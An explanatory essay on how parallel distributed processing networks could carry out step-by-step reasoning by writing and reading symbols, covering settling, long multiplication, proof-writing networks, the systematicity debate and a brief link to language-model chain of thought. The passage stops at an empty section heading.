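# Pattern-completing networks that reason by writing and reading symbols: from parallel distributed processing to chain of thought

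## What is a pattern-completing network, and why is step-by-step reasoning a problem for it?

Parallel distributed processing, or PDP, is an approach in psychology and artificial intelligence that explains thought by the activity of many simple units working at once. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their co-workers set it out in 1986 in a two-volume book of the same name. PDP belongs to connectionism, the study of the mind through networks loosely modelled on nerve cells. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connectionism began in the 1940s, attracted less interest and funding after major flaws in the early models came to light, and revived in the 1980s.

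Networks of this kind are good at pattern completion, filling in a whole pattern of activity from part of it. It is much less obvious how they could carry out a proof or a long sum, where each step needs the result of the one before. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a chapter of the 1986 book, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues proposed that people get round this by writing symbols down, looking at them and writing the next ones. Language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which raises the question of whether they reason the same way.

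### Units, weights and settling

*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, describes a unit as a simple processing element that sends excitatory and inhibitory signals to other units. At any moment a unit has an activation, here a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on). In the easiest networks to follow, each unit stands for a hypothesis, such as "this room contains an oven". The connection between two units has a weight, which is positive if the two hypotheses tend to be true together and negative if one counts against the other. A stronger constraint has a larger weight. A unit may also receive input from outside the network, which acts as direct evidence for or against its hypothesis.

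Settling is the process by which the units adjust to one another until their activity is stable. It goes one unit at a time. Pick a unit at random and work out its net input: multiply the activation of every other unit by the weight on the connection from it, add these products up, and add the outside input. Then change the unit's activation *a* by this rule:

- if the net input is above zero, new *a* = *a* + net × (1 − *a*)
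- otherwise, new *a* = *a* + net × *a*

A positive net input pushes a unit towards 1, and a negative one pushes it towards 0. Each change alters the net inputs of other units, so the units keep updating until their values stop changing.

The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that this local tinkering has a global direction. If each weight is the same in both directions and only one unit changes at a time, the network moves towards states that satisfy more of its constraints. Rumelhart and his co-authors call the measure of this goodness of fit:

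G = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ + Σᵢ inputᵢ aᵢ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and aᵢ is the activation of unit i. Two active units raise G if the weight between them is positive and lower it if the weight is negative. As written, the double sum counts every pair twice. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, a chapter in a later handbook for running these models, counts each pair once, which makes it easy to see why Hopfield's result holds. The terms of G that contain aᵢ then add up to aᵢ times the unit's net input. The net input is therefore the slope of G with respect to aᵢ, so a unit whose activation rises when the slope is positive and falls when it is negative can only raise G or leave it unchanged.

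In a small example with invented numbers, a network has three units: oven, refrigerator and bathtub. The weight between oven and refrigerator is +0.6, and each has a weight of −0.6 with bathtub. Every unit gets an outside input of +0.2. The oven unit stays at 1, while the other two start at 0.5 and take turns updating.

| Unit that changes | Its net input | Refrigerator | Bathtub | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
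| (start) | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bathtub | −0.70 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Refrigerator | +0.71 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Bathtub | −0.91 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Refrigerator | +0.79 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The bathtub's first net input, for instance, is −0.6 from the oven, −0.3 from the half-active refrigerator and +0.2 from outside. The activations approach refrigerator 1 and bathtub 0, where G is 1.0. This is the highest G possible with the oven on. G is 0.2 if the other two units are off, 0.0 if both are on, and −0.2 if the bathtub is on and the refrigerator is off.

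Settling does not always find the best state, though. If the bathtub unit is held at 1 instead and the other two units start fully on, each of those two gets +0.6 from the other, −0.6 from the bathtub and +0.2 from outside. Their net input is +0.2, so both stay on, and the network remains in a state that represents a kitchen with a bathtub. That state has a goodness of 0.0, whereas the state with both units off has a goodness of 0.2.

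The handbook chapter gives a fuller example of this, a 16-unit network for the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as facing either of two ways. Each unit stands for one reading of one corner. A consistent reading has a goodness of 6.4, but some runs end with four corners read one way and four the other, which has a goodness of 4.8. Any small change from that state would lower the goodness, so the network stays there. Adding randomness and reducing it slowly makes this outcome less likely.

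### A network that fills in rooms

Rumelhart and colleagues built a larger network to show what completing a pattern amounts to. They asked two people to imagine an office and to say which of 40 descriptors applied to it, among them "ceiling", "bed", "toaster" and "very small". They did the same for a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, and repeated the round until they had 16 descriptions of each, 80 in all. Each descriptor became a unit. The network could have learned its weights from the descriptions, but the authors simply calculated them:

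wᵢⱼ = −ln [ P(i off, j on) × P(i on, j off) ÷ ( P(both on) × P(both off) ) ]

Suppose two descriptors are both present in 40% of rooms and both absent in 40%, and each appears without the other in 10%. The fraction is then 0.01 ÷ 0.16, and the weight is ln 16, or about 2.8. Two descriptors that occur independently of each other get a weight of zero. A similar formula gives each unit a bias, a constant input that is positive for descriptors present in most rooms and negative for rare ones.

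The researchers fixed "ceiling" and one other descriptor at 1 and let the rest settle. With "oven" fixed, a coffee cup came on weakly, then a sink and a refrigerator, then the size "small", then a toaster and a coffeepot. The final state also had walls, a window, drapes, a stove, a cupboard, a telephone and a clock. The network had filled in a typical kitchen from "ceiling" and "oven". Fixing "bed" gave a bedroom in the same way, and "desk", "bathtub" and "sofa" gave the other three rooms. The network's forty on-off units have about 1.1 trillion possible states, and it reached five of them from these starting points.

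The network stores a single set of weights that produces all five rooms, with no separate record for "kitchen". It can also produce rooms that match none of the five. When the researchers fixed both "bed" and "sofa", it settled on a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. They wanted this flexibility because psychologists had been explaining such knowledge by schemata, which had proved too rigid when programmed. Schemata are packaged descriptions of typical things and situations, with slots for the details. The room network is weak evidence about people. The researchers say that it was not a formal experiment and that they adjusted the data a little to bring out certain points.

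### One pattern at a time

The 40 units can represent a kitchen or a bathroom, but they cannot represent both as separate rooms at the same time. Switching on the items of both gives a blend, and blends of very different rooms have a goodness well below zero. Because a set of units holds only one pattern at a time, the network can process the parts of a pattern in parallel but has to process different patterns one after another.

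The authors suppose that settling takes a few tenths of a second and that the network then stays in the resulting state for about half a second. A mental event shorter than half a second would then be essentially one parallel process, while one that lasts several seconds would be a series of them. McClelland and colleagues similarly estimate that human thought changes state two or three times a second. These figures are working assumptions, but the argument doesn't depend much on their exact values.

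To add 2,768 and 4,635, you start with the rightmost column. Eight and five make 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. Six, three and the carried 1 make 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. Seven, six and 1 make 14, so you write 4 and carry 1. Two, four and 1 make 7, which gives 7,403. Each column after the first can't be finished until the carry from the column to its right is known. A network that took the columns in turn would have to keep each carry somewhere while it settled on the next column. Hinton (1988), in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, points out that the network can't keep an earlier result as the pattern it settled into, because the next pattern needs the same units. He suggests storing the result in a separate group of memory units or in fast-changing temporary weights.

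The network also needs something to move it from one step to the next, because once it has settled, it stays in the same state until its input changes. Rumelhart and his co-authors acknowledge this as a common criticism of their models.

In principle, one settling could do the whole sum if the network had separate units for every column and every carry. But that network would have a fixed number of columns, and the knowledge of how to add two digits would have to be repeated in each of them. Hinton describes the same dilemma in reading, where a network either has a separate set of letter detectors for every position in a word or applies one set to one letter at a time. He concludes that computations too elaborate for a single settling require a sequence of settlings.

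There is a further difficulty, which seems to me the more serious one for proofs and sums, if not for rooms.

Settling moves the network toward a good fit, which can tolerate a mistake. A room with one odd item can still be a bedroom, but one wrong carry makes a sum wrong. Rumelhart and colleagues themselves write that sequential, conscious thought is, on the face of it, what their models are "least well suited" to explain.

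### The rival view: rules applied to symbols

Step-by-step reasoning was not a problem for the theory that PDP set out to replace. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, write that from the late 1950s through the 1970s most cognitive psychologists thought the mind applied rules to symbols, much like a digital computer. In their example, a program forms the English past tense by retrieving the sounds of the verb, adding "-ed" and adjusting the pronunciation to suit the verb's last sound. The rule works for any regular verb, including one the speaker has never encountered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the philosophical version, the orthodox view for many years, in which mechanical rules operate on mental symbols stored in memory locations.

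This account easily explains how to do a long sum. One rule adds the digits in a column, and another stores the carry in memory until the next column is added.

The difficulties lay in tasks where many considerations affect one another at once. In "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", most readers assume the birdwatcher has the binoculars. If the two nouns are swapped, they take the binoculars to be the means of seeing. Both sentences have the same kinds of word in the same order, yet readers give them different grammatical structures. They attach "with binoculars" to the noun "birdwatcher" in the first and to the verb "saw" in the second. Rogers and McClelland note that readers choose between these structures by knowing that birdwatchers use binoculars and birds do not. Speed was another problem, because nerve cells are slow and recognising even a single word takes a vast number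 of small steps if a machine does them in sequence. Extra constraints slow a sequential machine down, but McClelland and colleagues observe that people get faster when they have more constraints to use.

The dispute was about more than parallel versus serial processing. The classical view can allow many symbol operations to run at once, and the PDP group agreed that thought is sequential over seconds and minutes. But they denied that explicit rules produce each state in the sequence, so they had to explain how a series of settled patterns could come to follow the rules of arithmetic or logic.

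### Language models, chain of thought and takeoff

A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are connection strengths, as in the 1986 networks. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. In one run of the model, called a forward pass, signals go through a fixed series of layers and produce one next token, whereas a settling network keeps cycling until its activity is stable.

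The program that runs the model adds the new token to the text and starts another forward pass. The text the model can read is its context, which includes whatever it has already written. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For the sum above, the model might write out each column and its carry before giving 7,403, and it could then read those carries in every later pass.

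Takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, for example by doing AI research. An intelligence explosion is an extreme takeoff. How fast a takeoff could go depends partly on what has to change for a system to reason better, since training new weights, writing longer chains of thought and building better tools take different amounts of time and computing power.

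## How could such a network do long multiplication?

Rumelhart and colleagues get a settled network to its next step by letting it change its own input. Part of the state it settles into specifies an action. The action changes what the person sees or hears, the new input makes the network settle again, and the new state specifies another action. In a board game, for example, the player settles on a move and makes it, the opponent replies, and the player faces a new position. The network plays a whole game by responding only to the current position each time.

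Input can change without any action by the person receiving it. Someone watching a film moves from one interpretation to the next because the picture keeps changing. The authors consider this answer first but find it too passive, because people also act on the world.

They then ask how people can do logic and mathematics if the brain works by settling and its basic operations are not logical at all. Their answer rests on three abilities:

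- People are good at matching patterns. They quickly settle on an interpretation of what they perceive, an ability they probably share with other animals.
- People are good at modelling the world, in the sense of anticipating what will follow from an action or an event.
- People are good at manipulating their environment, and especially at making it represent something. The authors think this is what sets human intellectual achievements apart from those of other animals.

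With practice, people can solve more and more problems by pattern matching alone. An expert chess player looks at the board and sees the right move, which the 1986 chapter treats as much like perceiving anything else. But few people, if any, can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. Children need five or six years to master just the hundred products from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9, according to Dallaway's *Dynamics of Arithmetic* (1994), a thesis that takes the 1986 chapter as its starting point.

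### The sum, cycle by cycle

What a person can see at a glance is the first step. With 343 written above 822, someone who knows the method sees that a 6 goes below the 3 and the 2 on the right. Once the 6 is there, the page looks different and prompts a different step. Rumelhart and colleagues stop after the 6, but the usual school layout ends up like this:

```
      343
    × 822
   ------
      686
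     6860
   274400
   ------
   281946
```

| Cycle | Line | What the person sees | Writes | Carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 686 | right-hand 3, right-hand 2 | 6 | |
| 2 | 686 | 4, right-hand 2 | 8 | |
| 3 | 686 | left-hand 3, right-hand 2 | 6 | |
| 4 | 6,860 | a new line, with the middle 2 to come | 0 | |
| 5 | 6,860 | right-hand 3, middle 2 | 6 | |
| 6 | 6,860 | 4, middle 2 | 8 | |
| 7 | 6,860 | left-hand 3, middle 2 | 6 | |
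| 8 | 274,400 | a new line, with the 8 to come | 0 | |
| 9 | 274,400 | one zero, with the 8 to come | 0 | |
| 10 | 274,400 | right-hand 3, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 11 | 274,400 | 4, 8, carried 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 274,400 | left-hand 3, 8, carried 3 | 27 | |
| 13 | answer | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | |
| 14 | answer | 8, 6, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | answer | 6, 8, 4, carried 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 16 | answer | 6, 4, carried 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | answer | 7, carried 1 | 8 | |
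| 18 | answer | 2 | 2 | |

The calculation takes 18 cycles, nine to multiply, three to write zeros and six to add. It uses only four different products: 3 × 2, 4 × 2, 3 × 8 and 4 × 8. The person makes 24 marks, including five carries. Because each carry is on the paper when it is needed for the next column, the network doesn't have to hold it in the units it uses for the next step. Rumelhart and his co-authors call this "real symbol processing" and suspect it is the main kind people can do.

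The person still has to keep some intermediate results in their head. In cycle 11 they have to remember that 4 × 8 is 32 long enough to add the carried 2, and in cycle 15 they have to add four numbers. Each of these cycles probably takes more than one settling.

The number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Dallaway counts each movement of attention and each recalled product separately, so 2 × 3 takes seven steps: look at the 3, store it, move to the 2, multiply, move to the answer space, write 6, and stop. By his count, 12 × 59 takes 64 steps, compared with eight rows in a table like the one above. At that rate, 343 × 822 would take about 144 steps. If each step lasts half a second, the duration assumed for a settled state in 1986, 343 × 822 would take nine seconds by the table's count and a little over a minute by Dallaway's.

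Someone working through these cycles looks very much like someone following rules. In the 1986 account, a production system (a set of if-then rules) is a useful approximate description of the whole sequence, but not of what happens within a cycle. On this view, a person who writes 4 and carries 2 has learned what to do when the page looks like that, and need not consult a rule to do it.

The network needs a goal as well as the sight of the page, because two numbers written one above the other might be there to add or to multiply. The authors treat a goal as another pattern of activation, which goes into the network along with what the person sees. They also suppose that a network could learn to set itself smaller goals that serve a larger one, but they don't work this out.

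### A network that learned the written method

The 1986 authors did not build a network that multiplies. They call their ideas about thinking "highly speculative and detached from any particular PDP model", and add in a footnote that not all four endorse the exact details.

Dallaway built such a network eight years later. At each step it received nine on-off inputs. Two gave the task, addition or multiplication. The other seven described the current situation, such as whether the network was attending to a digit, a ruled line or a blank, and whether the running total had passed 9. Activity went from these inputs through 35 intermediate units to 24 output units, each standing for an action such as moving left, multiplying or marking a carry. A program carried out the action whose unit was most active, and the network then received the inputs for the new situation. Each action came from one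 pass through the network, without settling, but the loop of acting on the page and then reading it again was the same.

The program around the network looked up the products, kept the running total and stored three positions on the page. The network had to learn the order of the steps. Its input showed that a digit was present, but not the digit's value.

The network needed some memory of its own to do long multiplication. Recalling a product doesn't change the page, so the network can't determine the next step from the page alone. Dallaway solved this by feeding the activity of the intermediate units back in as extra input at the following step. The 1986 account leaves out such steps, since it describes each cycle as a change to the page followed by a fresh look at it.

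Feeding activity back this way was common by then. *The Architecture of Mind* (Rumelhart, 1989) describes a network by Michael Jordan whose output units feed a group of context units, which keep track of where the network is in a sequence. Researchers had used versions of it to produce speech sounds, movements and melodies. A network can therefore get from one step to the next without writing anything down. Writing would have to help in some other way, such as by keeping 686 intact until it is time to add.

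Dallaway trained his network on 27 problems, from 1 + 1 to 12 × 99, in roughly the order that schools teach them. Training took about 33 million presentations of single steps. The network learned all the problems, including 12 × 59, which takes 64 steps. Kurt VanLehn, who had built a rule-based program that models children's subtraction, had written that it was hard to see how a connectionist system could produce such long sequences.

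After learning only 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and 11 + 11, the network could also add numbers of any length, as long as no column added up to ten or more. Dallaway tried it with 200 digits. The network didn't need separate units for each column, because the digits were on the page and it could go through them in turn.

The network did much worse on new kinds of problem. At each stage, Dallaway tested it on the next problem in the course. In 25 tests, it got six right, made an error known from children in nine, and did something that no study of children had recorded in ten. For 12 × 15 it gave 60, because it multiplied by the 5 and stopped, as some children do. For 12 × 53 it multiplied by the 3 and then added the 5 in the tens column, which gave 86. When given 12 × 90, it at one point wrote digits all over the page. Its childlike errors were of six kinds, out of the 102 in Dallaway's catalogue.

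Dallaway blames the poor match on his choice of inputs and actions rather than on connectionism itself. He may be right, but the answer 86 illustrates a general risk. Addition and multiplication look alike at many points on the page, and a network that responds to similar situations in similar ways can switch from one procedure to the other by mistake. Writing the steps down preserves the earlier results but doesn't make the choice of the next step any more reliable.

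### Playing tic-tac-toe without a board

The 1986 network built to illustrate sequential thought plays tic-tac-toe. It has 67 units. Nine stand for the possible moves and inhibit one another, so normally only one stays active. Eighteen represent the board, nine for the network's own pieces and nine for the opponent's, and each strongly inhibits the unit for moving to its square.

The remaining 40 units are hand-designed detectors, five for each of the eight lines that can win the game. One of the five detects that the line is empty. Two detect a single piece in an otherwise empty line, one for each player, and two detect a pair, again one for each player. Every detector excites the moves on its line. A pair has a very strong effect, since it means that somebody can win on the next move, and the network will win rather than block if it can do either. Single pieces and empty lines have weaker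 effects. On an empty board, only the empty-line detectors are active. The centre lies on four lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two, so the network usually opens in the centre.

Rumelhart and colleagues show the network settling on a move when it has the centre and the opponent has both top corners. As the detector for the opponent's pair in the top row gradually becomes more active, so does the unit for the top middle square. When that unit passes a threshold, its square becomes the network's move, which blocks the opponent. A real opponent's reply would then give the network a new board to settle on.

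The authors also wanted to show how the loop could run without the person acting on the world or perceiving it. They suppose that people have a second network, a mental model, which takes an intended action as input and predicts what the person will perceive next. This network would already be running, because people constantly form expectations. If its predictions replace the input from the senses, a person can try out an action without performing it. The authors suggest that this may be why mental practice makes people better at complicated movements.

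In tic-tac-toe, the network has to predict the opponent's reply, so a second copy of the network plays the opponent. The two copies differ only in that the board units for "own" and "opponent's" pieces are swapped. Each copy's move becomes input for the other, so together they can simulate a whole game. In the published example, the copy playing the opponent answers the opening badly and loses, probably because units update in random order, which sometimes leads the network to choose a weaker move when it is nearly as good as the best one.

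The demonstration shows that two settling networks can together produce an orderly sequence, with no separate controller deciding what comes next. But it falls well short of arithmetic. The network learned nothing, and all the knowledge of the game is in the detectors. It also plays out only one imagined game, without comparing what would follow from different moves. And a tic-tac-toe player never needs an earlier result that isn't visible on the current board, while keeping such results is the hard part of a long calculation.

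### Doing it in the head

People can do some sums without paper, which seems to conflict with the idea that they need external symbols. The proposed explanation is that people who have worked with written sums build a mental model of them, as they do of anything else they experience. They can then imagine writing the numbers down, "look" at the imagined page and imagine the next digit. On this view, mental arithmetic derives from arithmetic on paper through internalisation.

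The authors say the same about logic. Suppose that all A are B and no C are B. You can draw a circle for A, a larger one around it for B, and a third for C that touches neither. The drawing shows that no A are C. Most people could also work this out by imagining the circles, and the authors think this is the main way people solve such problems in their heads.

With this reply, success without paper no longer counts against the proposal, but the proposal becomes harder to test, because a person who reasons in a different way might perform just as well. The proposal comes with no experiment on this point. If it is right, people should be able to do a type of problem on paper before they can do it in their heads, and the mental version should keep features of the written one, such as working from right to left. Researchers can now look for internalisation more directly in language models.

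The imagined page also has a limit that paper lacks, because the network itself has to hold what is written on it. Someone doing the long sum mentally has to remember 686 from cycle 3 until the adding starts in cycle 13, while the same network works out the products in between. The authors allow for this by saying that mental calculation succeeds if the problem is simple enough.

The loop can also run through language. Two people whose networks turn a sentence into an interpretation and a reply can hold a conversation, and perhaps go through a logical argument. Someone with a good model of another person can imagine the conversation instead, and might even be convinced by the imagined opponent. Finally, the authors remove the other person, leaving a single network that both produces sentences and reacts to them. They connect this with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's writing on inner speech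 in the 1930s. They do not think all thinking is inner speech, since mental simulation can also drive a train of thought.

Recycling one's own words in this way can lose information. The state that leads to a sentence may be much richer than the sentence, which expresses only some aspects of it. Those aspects then strongly influence the next state. The authors call this role of language "almost Whorfian", after Benjamin Lee Whorf, a linguist known for the view that language shapes thought.

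It is also hard to say whether inner speech is internal or external. A person can follow a teacher's instruction, remember it and later give it to themselves, and the authors think that following it is essentially the same process each time. Saying it aloud produces something to hear, much as writing produces something to see. People working on hard problems in noisy places do talk to themselves aloud. The authors concede that when people produce the symbols themselves, the distinction between internal and external is "subtle at best", and they don't want to make too much of the point. For long multiplication, though, speech differs from writing in an important way, because a spoken 686 is gone a moment later while a written one stays on the page.

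### Rereading the page and inventing notations

Rumelhart and colleagues note that people can look again at an intermediate step they have written down, without regard to what it first meant, and may then find a better way to go on. For example, the last two digits of 822 are the same, so the second line of the multiplication will contain the same digits as the first, moved one place to the left. Because the first line is still on the page, someone can notice this without having planned to, then copy 686 and add a zero, which saves three multiplications.

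The notation also reduces the reasoning the person has to do. In cycle 12 the person is multiplying 300 by 800, but only has to work out 3 × 8 and add a carried 3, because the columns and the two zeros on the right give the digits their proper values. The paper makes the general point that insights into a problem become embedded in the representations people learn to use for it. People who learn such a representation can benefit from the insight without having had it or even understanding it.

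Studies of schoolchildren partly support this. Dallaway follows VanLehn's view that children learn written arithmetic mainly by copying worked examples, without understanding much of why the steps work. VanLehn could describe 85% of the errors he observed using a small set of visual and spatial features. None of the errors had to be described in terms of language, such as a confusion about "the tens place". We would expect errors like these from people who have learned what the page should look like.

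Learning the code is not trivial, however. Dallaway repeats a conversation with a four-year-old that the researcher Martin Hughes recorded. The child knew that two lollipops and one more make three, and gave the same answer for elephants and giraffes. But when asked how many "two and one more" is, the child said four, and later six.

Inventing a notation is far harder than learning one. The authors think people usually get their notations from their culture, where those notations developed from simpler ones over long periods. Even a new notation is usually a modified version of an old one. Teaching notations is therefore a critical part of what schools do.

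The authors also see that their account has trouble explaining how people invent notations. If people reason formally by matching patterns in a notation they already have, it is unclear how anyone could create a suitable one in the first place, since that seems to require some prior insight into the problem. They suggest that inventing notations may be the highest human intellectual ability, and admit that it may involve a kind of abstract thinking that falls outside their "simple-minded view".

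## Does the proposal explain how people reason formally?

Rumelhart and colleagues ran no experiments on people, and the network they built to show sequential thought played tic-tac-toe. Later researchers came closer to formal reasoning. In 1994, William Bechtel, a philosopher who taught symbolic logic, described a network that constructs proofs one line at a time.

Teaching proofs had given Bechtel a reason to take the 1986 idea seriously. He would explain why he took one step rather than another, but then a similar problem would come up in which a different step was better, and his explanation no longer held. He suspected he was making up the reasons afterwards. After enough proofs he just saw which step would help, and his students also seemed to learn this by practice.

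### A network that writes proofs

The network worked in natural deduction, a way of writing proofs in which each new line must follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. Its training proofs used five rules. One lets you write "A" if you have "A and B". Another lets you write "B" if you have "A" and "if A, then B". The proof below follows one of Bechtel's patterns, with an invented example. The aim is to show that a lamp is running on mains power and that its bulb is new.

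| Line | Pattern | Example | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p and q | The lamp is plugged in and its bulb is new. | given |
| 2 | if p, then not r | If it is plugged in, it is not running on its battery. | given |
| 3 | r or s | It is running on its battery or on mains power. | given |
| 4 | p | It is plugged in. | 1 |
| 5 | not r | It is not running on its battery. | 2 and 4 |
| 6 | s | It is running on mains power. | 3 and 5 |
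| 7 | q | Its bulb is new. | 1 |
| 8 | s and q | It is running on mains power and its bulb is new. | 6 and 7 |

The network's input had eight slots of 13 units each. One slot held the target conclusion, and the other seven held the lines so far. To write line 4, the network received the target and lines 1 to 3, and its output units produced "p". That line then became part of the input for line 5, and so on until all eight slots were full and only the last line was missing.

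Line 7 shows why the network needs all the earlier lines as input. Half of the target comes from line 6 and the other half from line 1. A network that received only the latest line would have had to keep "q" in its own activity through three unrelated steps. Bechtel's network received all the lines so far at each step, so it only had to recognise what comes next and didn't have to retain anything between steps.

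Bechtel made 1,008 proofs from 14 patterns by substituting different letters and reordering the premises. He trained the network on 756 of them and kept 252 for testing. After 500 rounds of training, it got every step of the training proofs right. It got 767 of the 936 inferences in the test proofs right, or 82%. In some of the errors, two letters came on together or none did. If the letters had competed so that exactly one came on, the score would have been 90.5%. Bechtel also tried six new patterns, and the network got 198 of 252 inferences right, or 79%. The small drop suggests that it had learned more than the 14 patterns.

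However, at 82% accuracy per step, the network would complete only 37% of five-step proofs correctly if its errors were random. It probably completed more than that, because it tended to repeat the same error in similar proofs. The scoring was also strict, since the network got credit only for the line that the pattern called for. After line 4, for example, "q" would have been a legal next line but would have been marked wrong.

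The "paper" in this test is also easier to use than real paper. Every line has its own slot, so the network never has to find anything on a page, but a longer proof would not fit. Dallaway's arithmetic network had to move around its page, which could be any length.

Bechtel and the psychologist Adele Abrahamsen trained another network to classify short arguments by form and validity. One invalid example was "If A, then not C. Not C. Therefore A". Guessing both form and validity would have scored 12.5%. After training on 384 arguments, the network classified 161 of 192 new ones correctly, or 84%, about as well as their average student. But students manage this after a few hundred practice problems, while the network's first round of training alone took 576,000 trials. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that students already know roughly what "if" means and can pick out a conclusion. This is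 a reasonable explanation of the gap, but it also makes the network poor evidence about how students learn.

Istvan Berkeley and colleagues trained a similar network with units that were easier to interpret. Some of what the network learned matched standard rules of logic, but it also learned rules of thumb, such as accepting an argument with "or" in it if nothing else about it stood out. A network can apparently learn to approximate rules without anyone giving it rules, though the approximation may include shortcuts that aren't logically valid.

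### Remembering the carry

In the 1986 account, people write intermediate results on paper. Cottrell and Tsung (1989), in *Learning Simple Arithmetic Procedures*, tested what happens when one of these, the carry in addition, is not written down. Their network added numbers column by column. At each step it received the two digits of the current column and chose one of four actions: write a digit, signal a carry, move to the next column or stop. The same two digits need a different answer after a carry, so the network had to remember whether there had been one. To keep the task small, the researchers used base 4, which has only the digits 0 to 3.

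The researchers compared Michael Jordan's design, which receives a fading record of its own past outputs, with Jeffrey Elman's, which feeds back the activity of its intermediate units, as Dallaway's network later did. Both learned to add. The researchers started with 1% of the 4,096 possible sums of numbers up to three digits long, and doubled the set each time the network had learned it. When the set reached 8%, the network could do nearly all the remaining sums. It missed 10% of 100 longer sums, but less than 1% after some training on longer sums.

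Cottrell and Tsung then changed the task so that the network had to move to the next column before signalling the carry. In base 4, 1 + 1 is 2 and 3 + 3 is 12, so the network writes a 2 in both cases, but only the second sum has a carry. Once it has moved on, its past outputs are the same either way. Jordan's design could not learn this version and only memorised the examples. Elman's could, because its intermediate units still held a trace of the digits it had seen, though it took about twice as long as before.

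So a network can hold a carry without writing it down, and the 1986 account is too strong if it means that every intermediate result has to go on paper. But someone who writes the 2 and forgets the carry is in the same position as Jordan's network, because a record of past outputs preserves only what those outputs express. Holding even one carry also took a lot of training. Long multiplication requires nesting one procedure inside another, which Cottrell and Tsung doubted their networks could do very deeply.

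### Does systematic thought need symbols in the head?

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that good scores on tasks like these would not make connectionism an adequate theory of thought. Their argument has five steps:

1. The ability to think some thoughts goes with the ability to think others. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and anyone who can infer A from "A and B and C" can infer it from "A and B". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity.
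2. It is too regular to be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind should explain why it has to be so.
3. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to the way the parts are arranged. A mind that can combine "John", "loves" and "Mary" into one of the two thoughts has everything it needs for the other.
4. The states of a connectionist network have no parts of this kind. One pattern of activity can stand for "John loves Mary" without the network having any pattern for "Mary loves John".
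5. A connectionist therefore has to leave systematicity unexplained or build a network that does have such parts and rules. But then the network is only a way of running a classical symbol system.

Building a network that happens to be systematic does not answer this, because connectionism also allows networks that are not. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin stressed in 1990 that a designer could just as well wire a network so that one thought about John and Mary always came with a representation of *The Last of the Mohicans*.

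Bechtel and Abrahamsen reply to the third step. They suggest that the systematic structure may be in the language people use, so the brain would not need a copy of it. The sentence "John loves Mary" has separate words, whether written or spoken. A child learns to handle such sentences by recognising patterns, and after learning enough of them can also handle "Mary loves John". By writing a sentence, rereading it and adding to it, people can then build structures too complicated to produce all at once.

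They concede that Fodor and Pylyshyn would not be satisfied, because learning a language this way doesn't guarantee systematicity. But they doubt that thought is as systematic as the argument requires. Young children's language isn't fully systematic. The ability to nest one phrase inside another develops late, and even adults have trouble with it. Morten Christiansen trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial version of English. It handled one clause inside another but went wrong on "cats who John who dogs love chases run", at about the depth of nesting where people get confused.

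Fodor and Pylyshyn had already considered whether systematicity might come from language. If it did, they wrote, many animals should be able to represent one thing's relation to another but not the reverse. It is hard to believe that an animal could see that the dog is chasing the cat but be unable to see that the cat is chasing the dog. Defenders of internal symbols still cite evidence from animals and young children, along with studies of adult perception.

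The reply also requires the network to have at least some sensitivity to structure, because the order of written symbols only helps a reader that responds to it. "Mary loves John" has to put the network into a different state from "John loves Mary", one that depends on who loves whom. This sensitivity could be learned and imperfect, as it seems to be in Bechtel's network, which got about a fifth of the steps wrong on unfamiliar patterns, whereas a program that applied the five rules directly would never write an illegal line. The reply is more convincing about proofs and algebra, where people learn the notation and make mistakes, than about the simple thoughts that people may share with animals.

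### Following instructions and having a skill

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) explains why a beginner at chess recites the rules while an expert sees the move. It divides the mind's work between a conscious rule interpreter and an intuitive processor. Smolensky also co-wrote the 1986 chapter.

The rule interpreter follows step-by-step instructions in words. Smolensky compares it to a machine that runs programs supplied by the culture, such as scientific methods, laws and the rules of an organisation. Putting knowledge into words makes it available to many people, lets them check one another's conclusions and allows beginners to act before they have experience. He describes the digital computer as a machine that follows the sort of instructions people can follow fairly reliably, but much faster and without mistakes. So it is unsurprising that computer programs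 are good models of beginners doing physics problems.

The intuitive processor does nearly everything else, including perception, fluent speech and practised movement. As people acquire a skill, it takes over from the rule interpreter. Smolensky rejects the classical assumption that experts run the same rules as beginners, only faster and unconsciously. He holds that the intuitive processor is a connectionist network, and that any account of it in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

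He suggests that in a proof, intuition could propose the next step and the rule interpreter could check that it is valid. The 1986 account has no such check, and Bechtel's network would have benefited from one. But mathematicians do not check everything either. They write "it is easily seen that" and leave out many steps, and sometimes no valid steps can fill the gap.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen find the division too sharp. They would treat a rule as a pattern that a network has learned to keep unusually separate from others, so that it works the same way in every context. The same kind of network would then produce all skills, from very rule-like to not at all rule-like. This fits the 1986 account better, because following an instruction becomes another skill that a pattern-completing network can learn. But their view doesn't explain how a network keeps a rule separate, and exact reasoning requires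 that separation.

### Whose properties are they?

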